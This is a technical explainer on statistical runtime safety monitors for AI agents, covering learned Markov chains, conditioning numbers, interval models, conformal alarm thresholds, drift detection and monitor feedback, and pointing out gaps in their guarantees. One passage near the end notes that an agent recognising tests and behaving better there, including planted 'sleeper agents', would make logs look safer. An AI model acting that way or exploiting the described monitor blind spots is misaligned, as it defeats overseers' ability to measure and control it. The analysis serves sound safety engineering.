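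The *conditioning number* $B$ measures this growth. A state is undecided if a run from it may still either reach the bad state or avoid it. Each undecided state has a probability that the outcome is settled within $\ell$ steps. $B$ is $\ell$ divided by the smallest of these probabilities, for the property that gives the largest result. In the example, the outcome is settled at each step with probability 0.001, so $B=1{,}000$. If the errors in the probabilities out of any one state add up to at most $\eta$, the error in the risk is below $B\eta$. Here the two errors add up to 0.0002, so the bound is 0.2, twice the actual error.

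To keep the final error within $\varepsilon$, ProbGuard's stopping rule requires the following number of visits to each state $s$:

$$n_s\ge(1.1B)^2\cdot\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\left(d_s-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $d_s$ is the largest distance from 1/2 among the estimated transition probabilities out of $s$. The important part is $B^2$. For the car with three states, the formula gives about 73 million visits to "driving", or 73,000 complete runs.

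The ProbGuard paper reports these requirements for its own models, again with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$:

| Domain | Conditioning number $B$ | Traces required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household agents | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | Every state, all CTL properties |
| Simulated cars | $10^7$ to $10^8$ | 185 to 1,016 | One property, from the start |

The household chains do better because the agent moves forward through its task, for example by picking up an object, opening a cupboard and putting the object away. For the cars, the smallest conditioning number in the table would mean at least $5.6\times10^{15}$ visits to each state, or nearly 18 million years of driving at ten steps a second. The developers therefore chose plain frequencies and the less demanding guarantee for the cars.

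Two figures in the table are hard to explain. The less demanding formula never gives more than 185 traces at these settings, whatever the risk, so the 1,016 must reflect another requirement that the paper doesn't describe. The 100,000 traces for household agents look too few. With $B=481$, the formula requires at least 13 million visits to each state, so every state would have to occur about 130 times per trace on average.

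The cars need so many runs largely because their logs record the same state ten times a second. The developers could delete consecutive repeats from the log, but only for rules with no deadline. In an unsmoothed chain this leaves every reachability probability unchanged, because steps that stay in the same state cancel out of the equations. The example car would then go from "driving" to a crash or an arrival with probability 1/2 each, $B$ would fall from 1,000 to 1, and 285 runs would satisfy the formula instead of 73,000. Deleting repeats helps less if the car moves back and forth between two states many times, but it might make this guarantee practical for the collision rule.

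### Gaps in the proof

ProbGuard's algorithm checks the number of visits only for states that appear in the traces, but the proof assumes that the learned chain and the true one have the same states. Suppose an agent enters some dangerous state in one run out of 1,000. The chance that 530 traces all miss it is 59%. The algorithm could then stop and declare the model sufficiently accurate, although the model contains no risk figure for that state. This has little effect on the estimated average risk of a run, since the agent rarely enters the state, but the monitor would be unable to look up the risk when the agent did enter it.

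Requiring visits to every conceivable state would not solve this, because the algorithm would never stop if one of them were unreachable. Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati (2018) show in *On Learning Markov Chains* that the difficulty is general. They measure the error at the state whose estimated outgoing probabilities are furthest from the true ones. If transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error does not shrink as the log grows. It stays as large as it would be if one assigned equal probabilities to all successors without any data.

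A guarantee becomes possible if every transition has at least some known probability $q$. The expected squared error in the worst state of a $k$-state chain is then at most about $(1-1/k)/(nq)$ after $n$ steps, so halving $q$ doubles the log length needed for the same bound. Agent models do not meet this condition exactly, since many of their transitions are impossible, but their rarely visited states also require longer logs. Predicting the next step of a typical run is much easier, as Hao and colleagues also show, because rare states contribute little to the average error. A safety monitor cannot rely on a low average error, since accidents often begin in unusual states.

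The stopping rule causes a second problem. The algorithm tests its requirement after every new trace and stops the first time all states pass. The required precision depends on $B$, which the algorithm computes from the same traces. Each test is another chance to stop on a log that passes by chance, and the proof doesn't account for this. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of tests in advance and dividing $\delta$ among them. For the guarantee that needs 185 traces with one test, ten planned tests would raise the requirement to 300.

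ProbGuard's proof also takes $\eta$ to be the largest single error out of a state, but the limit $B\eta$ applies when $\eta$ is the sum of those errors. Suppose the example car can crash in two ways and arrive in two ways, each with probability 0.00025. If the learned chain overestimates each crash probability by 0.0001 and underestimates each arrival probability by 0.0001, it predicts a 70% risk instead of 50%. According to the proof, the prediction could be off by at most ten percentage points. Requiring a smaller error for each transition would fix this but would take more traces.

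Smoothing creates a smaller mismatch. The factor 1.1 in the formula allows smoothing to add a tenth to the statistical error, but staying within that allowance requires choosing the smoothing constant separately for each state. ProbGuard uses $\alpha=1$ everywhere. For a state with four successors, where all 200 observed visits led to the same one, this shifts the four probabilities by a total of 0.029, which exceeds the allowance of 0.01 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

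The guarantee that needs more traces depends on the Markov property, unlike the one that needs fewer. It assumes that each visit to a state is an independent observation of what happens next. If the state "driving" covers both a car on an empty road and a car behind a lorry, a thousand visits in one run mostly repeat the same situation. The ProbGuard paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction.

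### Models with intervals instead of single numbers

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) show how to learn the interval MDPs that Storm can check. They then compute the policy that does best if every probability takes the worst value in its interval. If the result is not good enough, they collect more data and repeat. A monitor could use the same kind of model to report the highest risk compatible with the log.

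With $N$ observations of an action in a state, the Hoeffding bound gives an interval of

$$\hat P\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of error. To cover $m$ transitions at once, one replaces $\gamma$ by $\gamma/m$, which widens the intervals. (The paper's printed formula divides the width of the interval by $m$ instead. This must be a slip, since larger models would then get narrower intervals.)

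The log of 100 commits has four transitions, because each commit is made with or without a test run and leads to a broken or a successful build. At 95% confidence for all four, the risk of a broken build is at most 26% after tests and at least 50% without them. So 100 commits are enough to show that tested commits are safer, although neither risk is known precisely.

Loops make the intervals much less useful. In the earlier log of 30 steps from "working", the agent kept working 27 times, finished three times and never committed a violation. With a half-width of 0.28, the intervals allow the probability of a violation to be as high as 0.28 at each step and the probability of finishing to be close to zero. The highest risk of an eventual violation compatible with these intervals is therefore almost 100%.

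If the proportions stayed the same, bringing this worst case down to 10% would take about 24,000 steps, or 2,400 runs. Counting whole runs would establish the same 10% limit after 29 runs without a violation. Hoeffding intervals are especially wide for rare events, and exact binomial intervals would reduce the 2,400 runs to roughly 60.

Suilen and colleagues assume they know which transitions are possible, so intervals do not solve the problem of unseen states. They also describe a second kind of interval, which starts from a prior estimate and can widen again when new data contradict it. It therefore suits systems that change, whereas the Hoeffding guarantee assumes the probabilities stay fixed.

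### Calibrating the alarm instead of the model

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the monitor's alarms without requiring an accurate model. The ProbGuard paper mentions related work that uses it to forecast a system's future states with a guaranteed coverage rate. The same method could set ProbGuard's threshold.

Suppose developers hold out 30 runs that ended in a violation when they learn the chain. For each run, they record the lowest value of $P_{safe}$ that the monitor predicted while there was still time to act. They set $\theta$ just above the 28th smallest of these values. If the next violating run comes from the same source as these 30, the probability that it triggers a timely alarm is at least $28/31$, or about 90%. The argument uses only the ranks of the values, so it holds even if $P_{safe}$ is badly calibrated and the Markov property fails.

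A high $\theta$ may still produce constant false alarms. The developers can limit these in the same way with 30 safe runs. If $\theta$ is no higher than the third-lowest value among them, the probability of a false alarm on the next safe run is at most $3/31$, or about 10%. If the model is weak, no $\theta$ will meet both limits, and the developers would see this from the two sets of runs before deployment.

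The guarantee holds on average over runs and possible calibration sets. It doesn't mean that a run with a predicted risk of 20% will end badly one time in five. It also requires examples of violating runs, and a higher detection rate requires more of them. A 99% detection rate needs at least 99.

### Bounds that hold under any correlation

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps in a Markov chain relies on the Markov property. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) removes this kind of assumption from a different type of monitor. Before each tool call, the monitor computes the highest probability that the call would violate a security policy, given what the agent has done so far. It does not learn a Markov chain or forecast what the agent will do.

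In their main example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. A classifier gives a 90% probability that A is confidential and 20% that B is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak through A is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and the total is

$$0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=27.2\%.$$

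But the tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that A contains. The probability that A is confidential *and* the tool fails can then be as high as 10%, the smaller of the two figures. In the worst case, these leaks never coincide with B being confidential, so the total is $10\%+20\%=30\%$. With a limit of 30%, the monitor blocks the transfer, but would allow it if the total were calculated assuming independence.

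Computing the exact worst case requires searching every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a simpler optimization problem that tracks only single events and pairs. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case. On command-line tasks, the monitor blocked every transfer whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and took 0.22 seconds on average. Simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60–70% of those transfers.

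These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not that it prevented real leaks. The researchers generated the classifier's probabilities at random and added the final transfer to each task themselves. They also excluded tasks whose exact worst case they could not compute.

The monitor also still needs data to set its initial probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues derive a tool's failure rate from test runs, using the same type of bound as for the clean runs above. If a redaction tool did not fail in 30 tests, the monitor has to assume a failure rate of 9.5%.

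Worst-case bounds soon become useless for long runs. In the smoothing example, a risk of 2.9% per visit became 45% over 20 visits. If the visits may be correlated in any way, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9% to 59%, and the upper limit reaches 100% after 34 visits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. Developers can tighten the bound if they know how the events are related, but that knowledge also has to come from data or assumptions about the system.

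## When the learned model no longer describes the agent

Recording more traces reduces the random error in a learned chain, but it does not help if the abstract state omits something that affects the agent's behavior, or if the current run differs in kind from the logged ones. Both are likely with AI agents. An agent's next action may depend on something it read forty steps ago, the monitor's alerts change what the agent does, and the company that supplies the language model may update the model without notice.

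### History that the abstract state leaves out

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's policy as a function of its whole history of observations, actions and rewards up to the present step. The ProbGuard paper also describes an agent whose policy depends on the interaction history, but then models the agent as a Markov chain over a few predicates. The first threat to validity it lists is that a coarse abstraction may omit delayed effects or dependence on history, which biases the transition probabilities and the risk estimates.

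The problem comes more from the abstraction than from the language model. If each state contained the agent's complete context and everything in its environment, the Markov property would hold almost by definition, but no state would ever occur twice. Any grouping that makes states recur may discard information that still affects the agent's actions.

Agents that keep notes between tasks are even harder to model. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents, that this memory lets changes accumulate within a single deployment. Two runs of the same task a month apart may then follow different probabilities, even if nobody has changed the agent.

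### Testing for missing history

One test compares the chain with a *second-order* chain, whose transition probabilities depend on the current state and the one before it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}=-2(\ell_2-\ell_1)+2(k_2-k_1).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the first- and second-order chains, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of free parameters. A positive result favors the first-order chain.

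Suppose the log of 100 commits records only tool calls and build results, so that all commits share one state. The first-order chain gives each commit a 33% chance of breaking the build, and the log-likelihood of the 100 outcomes is −63.4. The second-order chain also uses whether the previous call was a test run. It has one more parameter and a log-likelihood of −34.4, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}\approx-56$. The test correctly detects that the build result depends on the previous call.

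On small logs the test has little power. A first-order chain with $m$ states has up to $m(m-1)$ free parameters and a second-order chain up to $m^2(m-1)$, which for 16 states means 240 and 3,840. The second-order chain must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than 3,600 to be selected. If a log has 30 runs of 50 steps each, and the first-order chain leaves one bit of uncertainty per step, that chain's log-likelihood is about −1,040. Even a second-order chain that predicted every step with certainty would raise it by only about 1,040, so the test would favor the first-order chain whatever the agent did.

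Counting only the combinations that occur in the log reduces the penalty, and comparing the chains on held-out runs removes the need for one. But a second-order chain may also do badly on held-out runs because it had too little training data, so a better score for the simpler chain is weak evidence that history doesn't matter.

The test also looks back only one extra step. Suppose the file-handling agent edits some files ($E$) between choosing a folder and finishing:

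| Path in the log | Runs |
|---|---|
| $A\to E\to X\to$ good | 50 |
| $B\to E\to X\to$ bad | 50 |

The state before $X$ is now $E$ in all 100 runs, so a second-order chain predicts the outcome no better than a first-order one. Both give a risk of 50% at $X$, although the agent's choice of folder two steps earlier determined the outcome.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps until success. The test would expose the problem with the car that always needs exactly 40 steps to stop, because the chain predicts that 63% of runs have stopped by step 39, when none has. But it would miss the problem in the file example, where the chain predicts the right number of successes at the right time and is wrong only about which runs succeed.

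The paper's fitted chains passed this test on all seven sets of held-out traces, but those traces came from controlled simulations. The paper leaves raw logs from real agent benchmarks to future work. If either test fails, the paper advises developers to divide the log into segments, for example by task type, before pooling the counts.

Another check compares the observed two-step transition frequencies with $T^2$, which gives the two-step probabilities in a Markov chain with transition matrix $T$. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to hidden states inferred from reasoning models and finds a first-order chain adequate in most cases. The result may not hold for an agent's tool calls. In the longer file example, the two-step check finds no problem, but a three-step check would, because the chain predicts that half the runs at $A$ are in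 "bad" three steps later, and none are.

This check can be extended to the end of the run by comparing each abstract state's predicted risk with the share of held-out runs through that state that ended badly. Such a calibration check requires many runs. For example, ProbGuard's chain for a left turn gives two states risks of 47.15% and 56.78%. With 30 runs through a state, the observed share has a margin of about ±18 percentage points, which is too wide to tell these risks apart. A margin of ±5 points requires about 385 runs through each state.

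A well-calibrated state can still combine runs that are likely to end differently, as $X$ does at 50%. Developers can check for this by grouping the runs through a state by some feature of their history, such as the folder the agent chose or the number of steps so far, and comparing how the groups ended.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal test of the Markov property that also handles states made of many real numbers. The test trains a forward predictor, which estimates the next state from the current state and action, and a backward predictor, which estimates the previous state and action from the current ones. If the Markov property holds, their errors are uncorrelated. The test measures this correlation for many random transformations of the data and several time gaps, and rejects the Markov property if the largest value is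 too high.

Shi and colleagues also use the test to choose how much history to include. They define the state as the last $k$ measurements and increase $k$ until the test no longer rejects. If it rejects for every reasonable $k$, they suspect a hidden variable that no amount of logged history can replace.

The test assumes that actions come from a fixed policy that uses only the current state, but a language model uses its whole context. It also assumes that the distribution of states stays the same throughout a run, but a coding agent tends to read files early and commit late. The test's error guarantee therefore does not directly apply to agent logs.

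### What a longer memory costs

Adding memory to a chain multiplies its states. The table assumes eight abstract states and a log of 1,500 steps.

| Steps of history in each state | Possible states | Average observations per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 188 |
| 2 | 64 | 23 |
| 3 | 512 | 3 |

With three observations, the smoothing constant largely determines the estimates. If all eight successors are allowed and $\alpha=1$, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of $1/(3+8)$, or about 9%.

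A well-chosen flag adds far fewer states. A flag for "tests have passed since the last edit" at most doubles the number of states, and it preserves the information for as many steps as necessary. But someone has to know that this fact matters in order to add the flag.

An algorithm can also lengthen the memory only where this improves prediction. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* describes one that learns from a single long log. It keeps a longer history only if that history occurs often enough and improves the prediction of the next observation by at least a set amount. For the coding agent, it might keep the call before a commit but no extra history elsewhere.

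On three sensors in a water treatment plant, the algorithm found that one step of history was enough, and the chain gave the next reading an average probability of at least 0.97. According to the paper, the readings change slowly and smoothly. They are easy to predict because each one is nearly always close to the last, and we can't expect the same of an agent's tool calls.

### How far learned models missed the true probability

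Wang and colleagues cite the same study, by an overlapping team, when they warn that results from learned models can deviate significantly from the true ones. The study tested AALERGIA and a genetic algorithm on standard benchmarks whose true probabilities a model checker could compute. It compared them with statistical model checking, which samples runs without learning a model, and allowed it the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

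Statistical model checking was much more accurate than the learning algorithms on most systems. The algorithms did well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but their estimates were very inaccurate on some larger ones. In some cases the error rose and fell as the training data grew, so developers who don't know the true probability couldn't tell which estimate to trust or when they had collected enough runs.

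One failure especially relevant to safety monitors occurred with a communication protocol. The event of interest was so rare that it never appeared in the training runs, so the learned models gave it a probability of zero. Sampling had the same problem there.

The other failure came from a protocol in which computers elect a leader. The true probability of success within $L$ rounds jumps as $L$ increases, but the learned models predicted a smooth curve and were far off for three, four and five rounds. Statistical model checking gave accurate values for all three. The learning algorithms had probably merged states from different rounds, much as "still moving" merges all stages of braking.

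These benchmarks were themselves Markov chains, so the algorithms had a correct model to find, which isn't guaranteed for AI agents. Statistical model checking had the advantage in the study, but it estimates the risk of a whole run and doesn't give a monitor the risk partway through one.

### When the monitor changes what happens next

ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without a monitor, then uses it to predict monitored runs. The agent may behave quite differently once an alert enters its prompt, but the chain still gives the same risk for the same abstract state. Re-prompting prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs in the household tests, and the chain does not account for this effect.

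This matters most when the monitor can intervene repeatedly. Suppose the monitor alerts the household agent at "away" and halts it if the risk is still high at the next step. Even if the agent responds to the alert, it may need several steps to walk back to the kitchen. The chain still gives it a risk of 62.5%, so the monitor halts it in the hallway and the stove stays on. Developers could add a predicate for "alert already given" and learn its transitions from runs with the monitor switched on. They would need to repeat this whenever they changed the alert's wording.

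Learning from monitored runs creates a different problem, because developers can't observe how a halted run would have ended. For example, a monitor might halt the agent whenever it reaches "away". Of 100 runs that start at "cooking", an average of 60 would then end with the stove off, and the monitor would halt the other 40. The next chain's predictions depend on how the developers treat those 40 runs.

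| Treatment of halted runs | Risk at "cooking" | Risk at "away" |
|---|---|---|
| True risk without a monitor | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Count as safe endings | 0 | 0 |
| Count as accidents | 0.40 | 1 |
| Delete from the log | 0 | State missing |
| Keep only the steps before the halt | Depends on "away" | No data |

The first treatment is dangerous. The new chain rates "away" as harmless, so the monitor stops halting there and the accidents return.

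*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the last treatment, the most honest of the four. It warns that the estimated probabilities of success and failure may be too low if many runs are cut short, but fewer than 10% of its own runs were. ProbGuard's monitor probably halted about 87% of runs in its strictest stop mode. Those halts also occur in exactly the states the model rates as dangerous, so the log would contain no evidence about whether those ratings are right.

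To keep collecting such evidence, developers could let a random 5% of flagged runs continue in a sandbox. This is slow, because estimating the risk at "away" to within ±0.1 takes 185 complete runs, which requires about 3,700 flagged runs.

ProbGuard avoids this problem because its chain stays fixed. TriCEGAR keeps learning from new traces. It only issues warnings, but whenever a person responds to one by stopping the agent, the log doesn't show how that run would have ended.

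### When the agent itself changes

Developers usually know when they have edited an agent's prompt or tools, but changes to the language model are harder to notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while customers keep using the same address. It cites a drop in the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written, from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June.

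*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior reversed between the two tests.

Another reported case is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a measurement fault might also produce eight results of exactly zero.

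A Markov chain and an MDP become outdated for different reasons. If the coding agent starts skipping its tests in 70% of cases instead of 40%, the risk of a broken build rises from 33% to 54%, but the chain still predicts 33%. The MDP's separate risks for running the tests (5%) and skipping them (75%) may remain correct. If someone replaces the test suite with one that misses more errors, both models are wrong.

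| Change | ProbGuard's fixed chain | TriCEGAR's rebuilt MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests less often | Outdated | Risk of each action may still be correct |
| A tool fails more often | Outdated | Corrects itself slowly |
| Agent gets a new tool | Uses old figures, or has none for a new state | Adds the tool after its first use |

The correction is slow because TriCEGAR never deletes old traces from its log, and Koohestani and colleagues don't describe giving them less weight. Suppose 5% of 1,000 tested commits broke the build, and a new language model raises the rate to 20%. After 100 commits with the new model, the estimate from all commits is only 6.4%, and after 1,000 it is 12.5%. An estimate from only the last 100 commits would react much faster, but it would vary by about four percentage points by chance.

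Rebuilding also changes the predicate tree, so an abstract state may cover different situations afterward. Developers would have to check that their threshold still gives acceptable results.

### Detecting the change

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for a related monitor, which compares an agent's reasoning with a reference path. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the agent, discards the reference and builds a new one before resuming the agent. The same rule would suit ProbGuard, since relearning a chain from 30 traces per task takes little effort, but the rule works only if the operator knows about the release.

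For silent changes, *RADE* (2026) suggests giving successive versions of a system the same fixed set of requests and measuring how often the outcome differs:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_x\left[g_t(x)\ne g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or authorizing an action. The measure does not detect changes within a type, so a coding agent that still commits but writes worse code would score zero.

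A language model's answers can also vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeating a request to the same version produced a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At a 7% rate, 12 or more of 100 answers would differ by chance about one time in twenty, so smaller changes would be hard to detect with 100 requests.

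Operators can also test the chain's predictions against new outcomes as they arrive. They could use LAR's sequential test, with a 5% limit on each type of error, to check whether the rate of broken builds has risen from 5% to 20%. The test would detect this change after about 20 commits on average, long before the rebuilt model reflected it. If operators restart the test each time it accepts the old rate, they can expect roughly one false alarm every 560 commits. Detecting a change in the rate of rare accidents would take much longer, about 1,000 runs for a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%.

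TriCEGAR's score for unusual runs may reveal a tool that has begun to fail more often. But the score ignores the agent's choices, so it would not directly detect an agent that had stopped running its tests.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes compatibility gates, automatic checks that block an update until it meets safety and performance standards. Customers can use these gates only if the provider lets them keep the old version until the update passes. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of the 262 papers they reviewed deal mainly with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time. They recommend deciding in advance which changes will invalidate earlier test results and how much retesting each change requires.

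### Logs that leave out the dangerous cases

A model can also be wrong when it is first deployed. By default, ProbGuard's algorithm samples inputs uniformly when it collects traces, but real users rarely spread their requests evenly. Suppose an agent handles ten types of task, one with a 40% risk and nine with a 2% risk. The average risk in a uniform log is 5.8%, but if the risky type makes up half the real work, the actual average is 21%. Developers can correct this by weighting the traces if they know the real mix and have logged every type.

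Weighting cannot account for a kind of failure that never occurred in testing. Koohestani and colleagues concede that the MDP may not cover the outcomes of a relevant behavior if the traces contain too little of it, and that the abstraction's quality depends on how representative the log is.

If an agent recognized tests and behaved better in them, the test logs would make it look safer than it is, and more test runs would not correct this. Such hidden behavior can also be planted in a model deliberately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work from 2025 on detecting such models, which are called "sleeper agents".

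### Ranking risks with a wrong model

The ProbGuard paper defends its small logs on practical grounds, arguing that the monitor gave useful warnings even without a formal guarantee.

A rough model might be enough, because a monitor with a threshold uses only the order of the predicted risks. If the chain doubles every risk, the operator can double the threshold $\theta$ and get exactly the same alarms. The predicted values matter only when someone reads them as probabilities or sets the threshold according to how bad an accident would be.

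But missing history can also change how runs rank by risk. In the file example, the chain gives runs at $A$ and $B$ the same risk of 50%, so no threshold can separate the harmless runs from the destructive ones. Suppose other runs pass through a state $C$, where the risk is 30% both in the chain and in reality. With $\theta=0.6$, the monitor intervenes at $A$, where nothing ever goes wrong, but not at $C$.

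The evidence so far on how often this happens is modest. In tests by Cho and colleagues, which used no hand-written predicates, ProbGuard's method ranked runs only somewhat better than chance. After the agent changes, the operator could use new calibration runs to reset the threshold, but this would not help if the method ranks runs in the wrong order.
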